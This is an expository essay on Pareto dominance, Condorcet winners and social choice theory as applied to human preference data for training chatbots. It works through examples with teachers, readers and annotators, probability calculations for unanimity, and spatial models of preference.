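# When one AI output can be better by everyone's standards at once

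## What it means for an output to be better for everyone

One AI output is better for everyone in a group than another when at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Economists call this relation Pareto dominance, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is a basic concept in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. Researchers now apply that theory to chatbots because developers train them on the judgements of many people, who do not always want the same thing.

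Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and gets two answers that are identical except that the first says Sydney and the second says Canberra. Presumably everyone who wants to know the capital would prefer the second. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a different kind of case, taken from a set of real comparisons, in which a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline for training, and the other begins to list acceptable methods. Someone who thinks it cruel to hit a dog and someone who thinks a light smack does no harm will probably choose different answers, and improving the prose of either answer will not make them agree.

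Real answers usually differ in several ways at once, some like the capital city example and some like the smack example. We need exact definitions to sort these cases.

### Dominance, frontier and majority

In an invented example, three teachers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, ask a chatbot for a rule on phones in their school, and it writes four drafts. Each teacher rates every draft from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

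| | A: no phones all day | B: no restrictions | C: phones at lunch only | D: same as C, but two paragraphs contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The four drafts are the menu, the set of outputs people have to compare. Each row gives one person's ranking. Ana ranks the drafts A, C, D, B; Ben ranks them B, C, then A and D tied; and Chloe ranks them A, C, B, D. The list of these three rankings is the preference profile. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses the term the same way for people who rank chatbot answers.

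Person i gives draft X the rating r_i(X). X weakly dominates Y if r_i(X) ≥ r_i(Y) for every person and r_i(X) > r_i(Y) for at least one. X strictly dominates Y if r_i(X) > r_i(Y) for every person. In the table, C strictly dominates D, since the ratings are 5 against 4, 5 against 2 and 5 against 3. A dominates D only weakly, because Ben dislikes both equally. B does not dominate D, because although Ben and Chloe prefer B, Ana prefers D and would rather have a muddled rule than none. One person is enough to break dominance, so the size of the group matters greatly.

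A pair that every person ranks the same way is a unanimous comparison. The menu contains six pairs, and only C against D qualifies.

Dominance uses only each person's own ordering. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to decide whether Ana's 7 expresses as much enthusiasm as Ben's 7. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory in the 1950s, held that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no meaning, and dominance is usable even if he was right. But it often leaves a pair of options unranked, as it does with every pair among A, B and C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a rule that places one option above another only when everyone strictly prefers it produces rankings that are consistent but often incomplete.

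Those three drafts make up the Pareto frontier, the outputs that no other output on the menu dominates. An output can be on the frontier even if most people rate it low. Two of the three teachers rate B below 5, but it is on the frontier because Ben likes it more than any other draft. The frontier also depends on which drafts are on the menu, and adding a single new draft can remove every current member.

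A Condorcet winner is an output that beats each of the others in a majority vote between the two. It is named after Nicolas de Condorcet, who analysed such votes in eighteenth-century France. Draft A is the Condorcet winner, although Ben gives it a 2. It beats B and C by two to one each, and D by two to nothing with Ben indifferent. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If Ana ranked three drafts in the order A, B, C, Ben in the order B, C, A, and Chloe in the order C, A, B, then two of the three would prefer A to B, two would prefer B to C, and two would prefer C to A. Dominance cannot form a cycle like this, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, everyone also prefers A to C.

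The "weak Pareto principle" requires a voting procedure to rank X above Y whenever every person strictly prefers X. It concerns strict dominance, and is called weak only because it demands less of the procedure. Ge and colleagues call the same requirement Pareto optimality, while Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call it unanimity or Pareto efficiency. All of these terms describe a property of a method for combining preferences, whereas dominance is a relation between two outputs.

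### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Everyone agrees on this answer" can mean at least four things, and draft C separates them.

Everyone prefers C to D, but C is nobody's first choice. If acceptable means a rating of 5 or more, C is the only draft that everyone finds acceptable. This is called universal acceptability, which means that every person's rating reaches some threshold. Whether everyone prefers C to what they have now depends on their current situation, which the table doesn't show. If the school already uses the muddled draft D, all three teachers gain from a change to C. If the school has no rule, which amounts to B, Ben loses. People may also have different starting points. If each teacher sets the rule in their own classroom, so that Ana bans phones and Ben allows them, a move to C makes both of them worse off by their own standards, though both find C acceptable.

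An output that is every person's sole favourite strictly dominates everything else on the menu, is the only output on the frontier and is the Condorcet winner. It may still be unacceptable to all of them if the menu was poor. Dominating one other output, or being acceptable to everyone, implies very little about the other standards. C strictly dominates D but loses a majority vote to A, and C is acceptable to everyone but dominates neither A nor B. Acceptability also depends on the threshold. At 6 instead of 5, nobody finds C acceptable, though everyone still prefers it to D. Using a threshold also means treating Ana's "somewhat agree" as equal to Ben's, a difficulty that dominance avoids.

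Majority preference is a separate matter too. Two of the three teachers would choose A over C, so a study that offered them only those two drafts would correctly report A as the better output. A study designed to find a draft all three could accept would also be correct to report C.

### Conflict, and what can pass for it

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, and Ben prefers B to A. Whether that is a real conflict depends on why they differ. Irreducible conflict is disagreement that remains after correcting rating errors, clearing up misunderstandings and adding missing alternatives. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) uses "irreducible" more broadly, applying it also to the multiple meanings of an ambiguous text.

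Rating error is the most obvious thing that can be mistaken for a real difference in standards. The people who compare outputs for training or evaluation are mostly paid annotators, who get tired, skim, and misjudge subjects they do not know. Zhang and colleagues collected examples of pairs on which annotators split. In one, the request is for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, which is a number whose powers run through the whole group. One answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. Annotators disagreed even though this pair is of the Sydney-and-Canberra kind. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors can be hard to detect, and that people may also perceive an error's impact differently. Two annotators who both see the mistake but differ on how much it matters have not made a rating error.

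*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or slips, and "signal" when the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better procedure can generally remove noise. Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement partly by whether the variation is random or systematic. Showing an annotator the same pair twice helps to tell these apart, since a random slip will often not recur and a settled preference usually will. But an annotator who cannot recognise a wrong algorithm today will probably not recognise it next week, so a repeated answer can also come from a consistent error. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) calls it "a difficult question" whether a disagreement comes from differing opinions, low confidence or inconsistent work.

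People may also read the request differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the chatbot introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it prints the program's command prompt and waits for input. Annotators who choose differently may have the same taste but disagree about what the user wanted. Missing facts about the user have a similar effect. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) discusses the question "Is coffee good for you?", where an answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit one person but be unacceptable to another with a health condition. The paper proposes adding follow-up questions and answers to the request, for instance to establish that the user has hypertension, so that every evaluator judges the two answers for the same person.

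Adding context works well for missing facts, but it can also hide real disagreement. One type of request that Malaviya and colleagues distinguish is subjective, such as who was the greatest philosopher of the twentieth century. If the added context states the user's philosophical leanings, evaluators may well agree on which answer fits that user. But they are no longer reporting which answer they themselves prefer, and they still disagree about that.

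Third, people's standards can seem to conflict because the available outputs don't include one that would suit everyone. Suppose Ana and Chloe want a ban because phones distract pupils in lessons, while Ben opposes one because pupils need to reach their parents. A fifth draft, E, locks phones away during lessons and lets pupils call home from the school office or collect their phones at breaks. If all three teachers give E a 7, it weakly dominates A and B, strictly dominates C and D, and becomes the whole frontier. The disagreement over A and B was real when E was missing, but it came from the limited options. Draft C doesn't resolve that disagreement, because Ana and Chloe still prefer A and Ben still prefers B, even though everyone can accept C. People can therefore disagree about which output is better even when they all find one acceptable.

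The menu of responses can change how much conflict a study measures, and a chatbot's menu is always a sample. Halpern and colleagues stress that the possible responses to a prompt are effectively unlimited and that annotators compare only a sparse selection of them. Failure to find a draft like E is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But if one pet owner wants the chatbot to condemn all physical discipline and another wants it to condemn none, no answer can give both what they want, however many candidates a model writes.

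Agreement can also be misleading when it rests on conflicting beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. No single estimate of the odds would justify the duel for both. Philosophers call this spurious unanimity. A chatbot could produce it by advising two friends to bet against each other on a match when each is sure his own team will win.

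### How comparisons train a chatbot

Much of the data on who prefers which output exists because developers need it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests, collect annotators' choices between pairs of its outputs, and use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each output a single score r. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them,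 and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

A single score doesn't record why annotators disagree. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A, a reward model that fits this pair exactly scores A about 0.4 points higher, whether the other 40 were careless, read the request differently or hold another moral view. Ge and colleagues observe that this way of fitting scores matches a tradition that treats people's judgments as noisy estimates of one common truth. That is a fair description of annotators judging answers about the capital of Australia. Ge and colleagues argue that it does not carry over to questions on which people legitimately differ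 in their values or priorities.

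## How often unanimity should arise by chance

People whose tastes have nothing in common will still sometimes rank two outputs the same way by luck. To interpret an observed agreement, we need to know how much agreement luck alone would produce. Social choice theorists usually calculate this with a model called the impartial culture, which assumes that each person is equally likely to hold any possible ranking of the outputs, that people's rankings are independent, and that ties never occur. Real preferences do not look like this, but the model gives a baseline for measuring how much difference a shared standard makes when we add one later.

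If n people compare outputs A and B, and each independently prefers A with probability 1/2 and B otherwise, then all n prefer A with probability 2^(−n), and all n prefer B with the same probability. The chance that they all agree is therefore 2^(1−n).

| People | Chance that all rank a given pair the same way |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.2% (1 in 512) |
| 100 | about 1.6 × 10^(−30) |

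If people choose between two outputs at random, each additional person halves the chance that they all choose the same one. Two people would agree on a single pair half the time, so their agreement is almost no evidence of a shared standard. If a hundred people independently choose the same output, luck is not a plausible explanation, and they must have something in common.

A menu of m outputs contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a few unanimous comparisons may turn up even when each one is unlikely. Three people comparing four drafts have six pairs to judge, and on average they would all agree on 1.5 of them by chance. The three teachers in the phone example agreed on one. With ten people and ten outputs, the average is 45/512, or about 0.09. A shared favourite is less likely than agreement on a given pair. Each of the other people picks the first person's favourite with probability 1/m, so all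 n people share a favourite with probability m^(1−n), which is 1% for three people and ten outputs.

### The size of the Pareto frontier

Since unanimous comparisons become rare as the group grows, fewer outputs dominate others and the Pareto frontier swells. Its expected size has a neat derivation. Write A(m, n) for the expected number of undominated outputs when n people rank m outputs at random, and line the outputs up in the order of one person's ranking, say Ana's, with her favourite first. Only the k − 1 outputs ahead of it can dominate the output in place k, because Ana prefers it to everything behind it. Ana already prefers those k − 1 outputs, so one of them dominates if the other n − 1 people prefer it too. The output in place k is therefore on the frontier exactly when it is undominated among the first k outputs in the eyes of the other n − 1 people. Their rankings have nothing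 to do with Ana's, so each of those k outputs has the same chance of being undominated, namely A(k, n − 1)/k. Adding up over all places gives

A(m, n) = A(1, n − 1)/1 + A(2, n − 1)/2 + … + A(m, n − 1)/m,

with A(m, 1) = 1, because a single person has one favourite and it dominates the rest.

For two people and ten outputs, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. Putting the two-person values back into the formula gives the three-person values, and so on for larger groups.

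| People | Undominated outputs out of 10 | Undominated outputs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 29 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 157 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 765 |

With ten people and ten outputs, dominance almost never rules out an output. These figures are averages, and individual menus vary. For two people and ten outputs, the standard deviation of the frontier's size is about 1.2. In one such menu out of ten, the two people share a favourite, and that output is the whole frontier.

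Several fields found this result separately. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points*, were the first to give an exact formula and the growth rate for a fixed number of people, (ln m)^(n−1)/(n − 1)!. *On the Variance of the Number of Maxima in Random Vectors* (Bai, Chao and colleagues, 1998) lists the later derivations, including one by Bentley, Kung and two co-authors in 1978 on the average number of maxima in a set of vectors, which affects the speed of computer searches. Barry O'Neill's *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981) has the set-up closest to ours, with n players bargaining over m outcomes and all rankings equally likely.

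The growth rate can mislead if used to estimate the number of undominated outputs. For five people and ten outputs it gives 1.2, when the true average is 8.1. Even at a million outputs it gives about 1,520, when the true average is near 1,880. It does correctly show that, for a fixed group, the number of undominated outputs keeps growing, but much more slowly than the total number of outputs, so the undominated share shrinks. With five people, that share falls from 81% with ten outputs to 16% with a thousand and 0.2% with a million.

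So more outputs shrink the undominated share and more people raise it. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2023) proves that, without ties, the threshold is n = ln m, where n is the number of people and m is the number of outputs. As m grows, the chance that a given output is undominated tends to 100% if the ratio n / ln m stays above some constant greater than one, and to zero if the ratio stays below some constant less than one. The change is gradual for menus of ordinary size. At a thousand outputs, where ln m is 6.9, a group of seven leaves about 40% undominated.

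Unanimity should rarely arise by chance in large groups, even with many outputs, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of outputs. The natural logarithm of a trillion is only 27.6, so for 50 people with unrelated tastes, nearly all of a trillion outputs would be undominated.

Coarse ratings change the threshold group size because ties make it easier for one output to match another. Jacobovic and Zuk count an output as beaten if some other output is at least as good for everyone. If each person gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down with equal probability, the threshold for m outputs is about 2.9 ln m people. A rough calculation gives the same result. In a group of n people, a typical output gets a thumbs up from n/2 of them. Another output matches or beats it if those same people also give it a thumbs up, which happens with probability 2^(−n/2). It therefore takes about 2^(n/2) outputs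 before one is likely to match or beat it, and solving m = 2^(n/2) for n gives about 2.9 ln m.

### Sampling until everyone is happier

Language models need little compute to write a draft, so a developer with one answer X might generate many more in the hope that everyone prefers one of them to X. Let s_i be the share of all possible outputs that person i prefers to X. A new random output beats X for everyone with probability s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n. If rankings are random, each s_i is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2 and the product averages 2^(−n). This suggests that the developer would need about a thousand attempts for ten people.

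For a typical output X, the chance that a random output beats it by everyone's standards is much lower than the average chance. If people's rankings are independent, this chance is the product of the shares s_i, where s_i is the share of outputs that person i prefers to X. The proof by Jacobovic and Zuk uses the logarithm of this product, which is the sum of the ln s_i. Each ln s_i averages −1, so for a large number of people n, the sum is close to −n and the product is close to e^(−n). For ten people that is about 1 in 22,000, while the average is 1 in 1,024. The average is higher because a few outputs that nearly everybody ranks low are very easy to beat. Most outputs rank high with at least some people, which makes them harder to beat. Suppose two people both place X exactly in the middle of their rankings. A random output then beats it for both with probability 1/4. If one of them prefers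 only 10% of outputs to X and the other prefers 90%, the probability drops to 0.09, although the average share is the same.

On this estimate, finding an output that is better than a typical one by everyone's standards takes about 20 random attempts for three people, 150 for five, 22,000 for ten and 485 million for twenty. Random sampling can therefore work for a small committee but not for a large public with unrelated tastes. An answer that the group already likes is harder to beat than a typical one. These figures assume that the attempts are random. Someone who knows people's reasons has better odds of producing an output like Draft E in the phone example, which met the reasons on both sides.

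The assumption that tastes are unrelated matters at least as much as the number of people. Fill and Sun (2024), in *On the probability of a Pareto record*, study how the chance that an output is undominated changes when people's evaluations depend on each other. If everyone has the same ranking, only the top output is undominated, so the chance is 1/m. If every output divides the same fixed total among the group, one person's gain is another's loss, so no output dominates another and the chance is 1. Fill and Sun prove that for any group of two or more, every value between these extremes is possible. Positive dependence makes the chance lower than it would be with independent tastes, and negative dependence makes it higher.

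Even a mild conflict of interest noticeably increases the number of undominated outputs. Suppose each output divides something between two people, possibly wasting part of it, and the outputs are spread evenly over all such divisions. Dominance is possible because some outputs waste part of the total. Out of 1,000 such outputs, around 55 would be undominated, compared with 7.5 under independence. The number of undominated outputs also grows with the square root of m, rather than with its logarithm as under independence.

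### Adding a shared standard of quality

People who compare chatbot answers usually have some standards in common, such as correctness. Shared quality is the part of an output's value that counts in its favour for everyone. A simple model adds it to personal taste. Let person i's preference for A over B be

D_i = Q + P_i,

where Q is the difference in shared quality, the same for everyone, and P_i is a personal difference. Person i prefers A if D_i is positive. Assume that Q and all the P_i are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, so that shared quality accounts for half of the variation in each person's preference.

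Everyone prefers A if Q + P_i is positive for every i, which means Q is larger than each of −P_1, …, −P_n. Q and these n numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and Q is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). By symmetry, everyone prefers B with the same probability, so the chance of unanimity is 2/(n + 1).

Two people therefore agree two-thirds of the time, and three people half of the time. The argument holds for any continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, not just the normal distribution, as long as Q and the P_i share it.

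If shared quality matters more or less than this, the correlation ρ between two people's preferences changes. It equals the variance of Q divided by the combined variance of Q and P_i, which is 1/2 in the equal case. Two people then agree with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This follows from a formula for the chance that two correlated normal variables are both positive. The formula is usually called Sheppard's theorem, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) credits Stieltjes with an earlier version. It gives 1/2 at ρ = 0, 2/3 at ρ = 1/2, and about 80% at ρ = 0.8. Large groups have no such simple formula, but the values can be computed numerically.

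| People | Unanimous at ρ = 0.5 | Unanimous at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 46% |
| 100 | 2% | 22% |

If tastes were independent, a hundred people would practically never all prefer the same output in a pair. When shared quality and personal taste count equally, they all agree on one pair in fifty. Unanimity is still rare, even though any two people agree more often than not. For a hundred people to agree, the gap in shared quality must outweigh the most contrary personal taste in the group, which typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

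Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, show how the chance of unanimity falls with group size n at other correlations ρ. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks like n^(1−1/ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this is n^(−1/4), so a group must grow about sixteenfold to halve the chance. At ρ = 0.2 it is n^(−4), so doubling the group divides the chance by about sixteen. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026), a paper on loans that default together, gives an estimate that also covers the case where A starts with an advantage, so that any one person prefers it with a probability above 1/2. The advantage slows the fall, but the exponent stays the same.

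The proof by Pinasco and colleagues also shows that at ρ = 1/2, the share of a very large population that prefers A is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100%. At least 90% of people would choose the same output on one pair in five, and they would split 60 to 40 or closer on another one in five. Near-unanimity is fairly common in this model but complete unanimity is not, so a study's result will depend heavily on whether it requires everyone or nearly everyone to agree.

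For three people, we can calculate how often all of them agree from how often two of them agree, without a model. When three people choose between A and B, either all three agree or exactly two do. So if two of them, picked at random, agree with probability a, all three agree with probability (3a − 1)/2. When a is two-thirds, this is one half, as in the table.

For groups of more than three people, how often two people agree does not by itself determine how often the whole group is unanimous. In the model above, two-thirds agreement between two people goes with 2% unanimity among a hundred. Suppose instead that on a third of all pairs of outputs, one is plainly better and everybody sees it, while on the rest each person chooses at random. Two people still agree two-thirds of the time, but a hundred people are unanimous on a third of the pairs. If every pair of outputs instead splits the population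 79 to 21, two random people again agree about two-thirds of the time, but a hundred would all agree on fewer than one pair in ten billion.

Careless ratings make recorded unanimity rarer still. Suppose everyone truly prefers A, but each person has a 5% chance of marking B by mistake. Ten people would then all mark A about 60% of the time, and a hundred people would do so about 0.6% of the time. In a large group, a few votes for B are therefore weak evidence that anyone really prefers it.

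### Majorities instead of everyone

Since unanimity disappears so quickly, a natural alternative is to require slightly less than full agreement. Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011), in *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, studied what happens when one option can beat another without being better on every count. Applied to a fixed group of n people, their result is that if an output needs the support of only n − 1 of them to beat another, the expected number of unbeaten outputs falls to zero as the number of outputs grows. If it needs the support of all n, the expected number of unbeaten outputs grows without limit. The weaker requirement can leave no output unbeaten because it allows outputs to beat each other in a circle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

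With three people, n − 1 is a majority, so an unbeaten output is a Condorcet winner. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that when 2k − 1 people rank m outputs at random, the chance that the outputs include a Condorcet winner shrinks like m^(−(k−1)/k). For three people, the chance is about 2.78/√m, or 28% for a hundred outputs and 9% for a thousand.

An intuitive argument explains the exponent for a group of three. An output will probably lose to some other output unless it is in roughly the top 1/√m of each person's ranking. If two people rank it lower than that, there is probably another output that both prefer. The probability that a given output is in the top 1/√m for all three people is about (1/√m)³. Any of the m outputs could be, so the overall chance is about m × m^(−3/2) = m^(−1/2). The exponent moves towards −1 as the group grows.

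A Condorcet winner can be even less likely than it is with random rankings. Sauermann describes a population in which the outputs are arranged in a fixed circle and each person ranks them in order around it from a random starting point. For three people and a thousand outputs, the chance of a Condorcet winner is then 0.3%. She proves that no other distribution of rankings gives a lower chance when people draw their rankings from it independently.

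The random model treats all outputs as equally good, but chatbot answers may differ in quality. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by using the Luce model. Each output has a weight, and a person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing an output from those left, with probability proportional to its weight. As long as all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls at the same rate as under random rankings, up to logarithmic factors.

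The result depends heavily on the condition on the weights. An output with ten times the weight of each rival has a 10 in 11 chance of beating any one of them in a given person's ranking, but against 999 rivals it comes first in that ranking only about 1% of the time. If there is a limit on how much better the best answer can be, it becomes unlikely to come first once the menu is long enough. The theorem is also about very long menus. For three people and a tenfold range of weights, its upper bound includes a factor of 64 million, so it gives no useful number for a menu of a hundred drafts. However, simulations by Liu and colleagues, in which one output had extra weight, do match the predicted rate.

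Social choice theorists have long complained that models like these make agreement look rarer than it is. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call random rankings "highly unrealistic" and cite work arguing that such rankings seriously underestimate how often a Condorcet winner exists. Even under random rankings, one exists at least 63% of the time with seven alternatives. They also cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that voting cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. Sauermann makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental. Some rentals are better than others, which is presumably why friends usually manage to book one.

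I find this criticism convincing for elections but less so for chatbots, because an election has few candidates and a chatbot can write thousands of answers. The number of alternatives still matters in more realistic voting models. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations of 15 voters with positions in a political space, in which the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with fifty.

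Group size also matters, and in the shared-quality model it affects the two standards in opposite ways. As more people judge a fixed menu of outputs, their personal tastes cancel out in the vote totals. The majority on each pair then increasingly favours the output with the higher shared quality, so the output with the highest shared quality becomes almost certain to be a Condorcet winner. But the chance that everyone prefers that output to a given rival keeps falling, because each new person might have an unusual taste.

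## Why some changes please everyone and others cannot

The calculations so far have treated taste as a random number, which is enough to estimate how often people agree but not to show what kind of change everyone would welcome. To give taste the structure this requires, political scientists usually use the spatial model, in which each possible output is a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as length or formality. Each person has an ideal point, the output they would like best, and prefers whichever of two outputs is closer to it. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) traces the formal version to the economist Duncan Black, who used it from 1948 to study committees voting on motions.

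Suppose three readers judge an answer only by its length, and their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 400 words. Cutting the answer from 600 words to 500 pleases all three. Cutting it from 300 to 200 pleases the first two, but not the one who wants 400.

The dividing line between two answers lies midway between their lengths. Anyone whose ideal is below 550 words prefers a 500-word answer to a 600-word one, and anyone whose ideal is above 250 words prefers a 300-word answer to a 200-word one. One answer is better than another for everyone only if everyone's ideal length is on its side of the line.

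When an answer is between 100 and 400 words long, adding words hurts the reader who wants 100 and removing them hurts the reader who wants 400, so all these lengths are undominated. Outside that range, moving to the nearer end helps everyone, but moving further may not. If an editor cuts 600 words to 100, the reader who wants 400 is worse off, because the answer was 200 words too long and is now 300 words too short.

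A majority is easier to satisfy than everyone. The 200-word answer would beat any other length in a vote because it is the middle reader's ideal. Black proved that the middle voter's ideal always wins when the options differ on a single dimension and the number of voters is odd. But replacing a 300-word answer with the 200-word one is still worse for the reader who wants 400 words.

### The convex hull

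With two features, such as length and formality, outputs are points on a plane. The line midway between A and B is perpendicular to the line joining them, and A beats B for everyone only if all the ideal points lie on A's side. Miller explains that the undominated outputs fill the convex hull of the ideal points, which is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. For three people, this is usually a triangle.

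Nothing beats an output inside the hull. To see why, suppose nobody prefers B to A. Then no ideal point lies on B's side of the midway line. A rubber band around points on one side of a straight line never crosses it, so the whole hull is on A's side too. B is on the other side, so it must be outside the hull.

Any output X outside the hull can be improved for everyone. Let P be the point of the hull nearest to X. In the triangle formed by X, P and any person's ideal point, the angle at P is at least a right angle, so the side from X to the ideal point is the longest. P is therefore closer than X to every person's ideal point.

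If an answer is longer or more formal than any reader likes, a developer can expect general approval for shortening it or making it less formal. Once its length and tone are within the range that readers want, further changes to either will suit some readers better and others worse.

How much of the space the hull covers depends on the number of people and the number of features. Adding a person can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. The hull of three ideal points is a flat triangle, no matter how many features a text has. If a writer can vary ten features independently, nearly every possible text lies outside that triangle, and some change would bring it closer to all three ideals. The same is true for any group with no more people than features. This is encouraging for small groups, although the gain may be tiny and real features of a text rarely vary independently.

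Measuring preferences by distance, as this model does, is a simplification. In *Euclidean revealed preferences*, Henry and Mourifié tested whether voters in three US national elections chose the candidate closest to them, and strongly rejected the model in all three. But some of the results hold under weaker assumptions. With a single feature, Miller requires only that a person's liking falls steadily as an output moves away from their ideal in either direction, even if it falls faster on one side. An answer longer than anyone wants is then still worse for everyone than a slightly shorter one, though the line separating people who prefer one answer from people who prefer another need not be exactly midway between the two answers.

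### Quality against fit

Nobody wants an answer to contain a false date, so correctness doesn't behave like length or formality. Election theorists face the same problem with charisma and experience, which all voters like in a candidate. They call such a trait valence and add it to the spatial model as a separate score. Azrieli (2010), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Multidimensional Spatial Models of Elections*, gives conditions under which voters' rankings are consistent with this combination. For chatbot answers, the valence score corresponds to shared quality. Someone with ideal point y values output X at

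v(X) − d(X, y)²,

where v(X) is the shared quality of X and d(X, y) is its distance from y. A is therefore better than B for everyone when

v(A) − v(B) > d(A, y)² − d(B, y)²

holds for every person's ideal point y. The right-hand side is the fit that a person loses when A replaces B, and it is negative for people who gain fit. A's quality advantage has to exceed the largest loss of fit that anyone suffers.

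Suppose three readers prefer formality levels of 1, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Draft B has a formality of 6 and contains a false date. An editor corrects the date and makes the text more casual, producing draft A with a formality of 4. The readers at 1 and 4 benefit from both changes. The reader at 9 was 3 points away from the draft and is now 5 points away. Measured by squared distance, this is a loss of 25 − 9 = 16, so this reader prefers A only if the correction is worth more than 16. If the editor had corrected only the date, all three readers would have preferred the new draft, however little they valued the correction.

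A quality advantage moves the dividing line from the midpoint towards B by (v(A) − v(B))/(2D), where D is the distance between the two outputs. With D = 2 and an advantage of 16, the line moves by 4, from 5 to 9, where the most reluctant reader stands. When the two outputs are otherwise alike, D is small, so even a small advantage moves the line a long way. This is why correcting a sum or a broken link can win everyone over. A change of tone or political stance makes D large and adds little or no shared quality, so the dividing line stays near the midpoint, usually with readers on both sides.

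The same three readers can look united or divided depending on which drafts they see. This can happen even if the two drafts stay at formality 4 and 6 and only the quality advantage of the more casual one changes.

| Quality advantage of the casual draft | Dividing line | Readers who prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | all three |
| 10 | 7.5 | those at 1 and 4 |
| 0 | 5 | those at 1 and 4 |
| −10 | 2.5 | the one at 1 |
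| −20 | 0 | none |

Each reader's tastes are the same in every row, but their disagreement about tone shows in their choices only when the answers are close in quality. As models make fewer mistakes, annotators may therefore disagree more often about which answer is better, even if nobody's values have changed. The same could happen if a developer discards the poor drafts before asking people to compare the rest. If most people prefer a good answer to a bad one, that is poor evidence that they have similar tastes.

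Azrieli points out that voters with different ideologies will plausibly also disagree about a candidate's valence, which the usual models treat as a score all voters share. For texts, a shared score seems safe when the error is a false date, but not when it is a loaded word, which one reader may call an error and another the accurate term. Readers may also care about the same error to different degrees. A correction then makes the text better by everyone's standards only if each reader gains more from it than they lose in fit.

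### Trading one feature for another

The convex hull result assumes that everyone gives the features the same relative weights. When two people weight them differently, both can prefer some other text to one halfway between their ideals.

Ines and Tom need a single guide to their company's new pension scheme. Its length can range from 0 (one paragraph) to 10 (a booklet), and its language from 0 (everyday words) to 10 (full legal terms). Ines wants 0 on both scales and Tom wants 10 on both, but they care most about different features. Ines is mainly short of time, so she gives length four times as much weight as language. Tom mainly wants exact terms, so he gives language four times as much weight as length. Each person's loss is the weighted sum of the squared distances from their preferred length and language.

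| Guide | Length | Language | Ines's loss | Tom's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both differences split | 5 | 5 | 125 | 125 |
| Ines decides length, Tom decides language | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Most of the way to that trade | 2 | 8 | 80 | 80 |

Ines and Tom both prefer a single paragraph in legal terms to the halfway guide, even though each gives up one feature completely. They both like the last guide even better. With squared distances, a small miss counts for very little, so Ines barely minds a few extra sentences and Tom barely minds losing a few technical words.

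How far the trade should go depends on how much the weights differ. If each person weighs their main feature w times as heavily as the other feature, the halfway guide gives each of them a loss of 25(1 + w), and the complete trade gives each a loss of 100. The complete trade is better only if w is greater than 3. A partial trade that stops at the best point gives each a loss of 100w/(1 + w), which is less than the loss from the halfway guide whenever w is above 1. So some trade is better for both people than the halfway guide whenever each cares even slightly more about their main feature than about the other.

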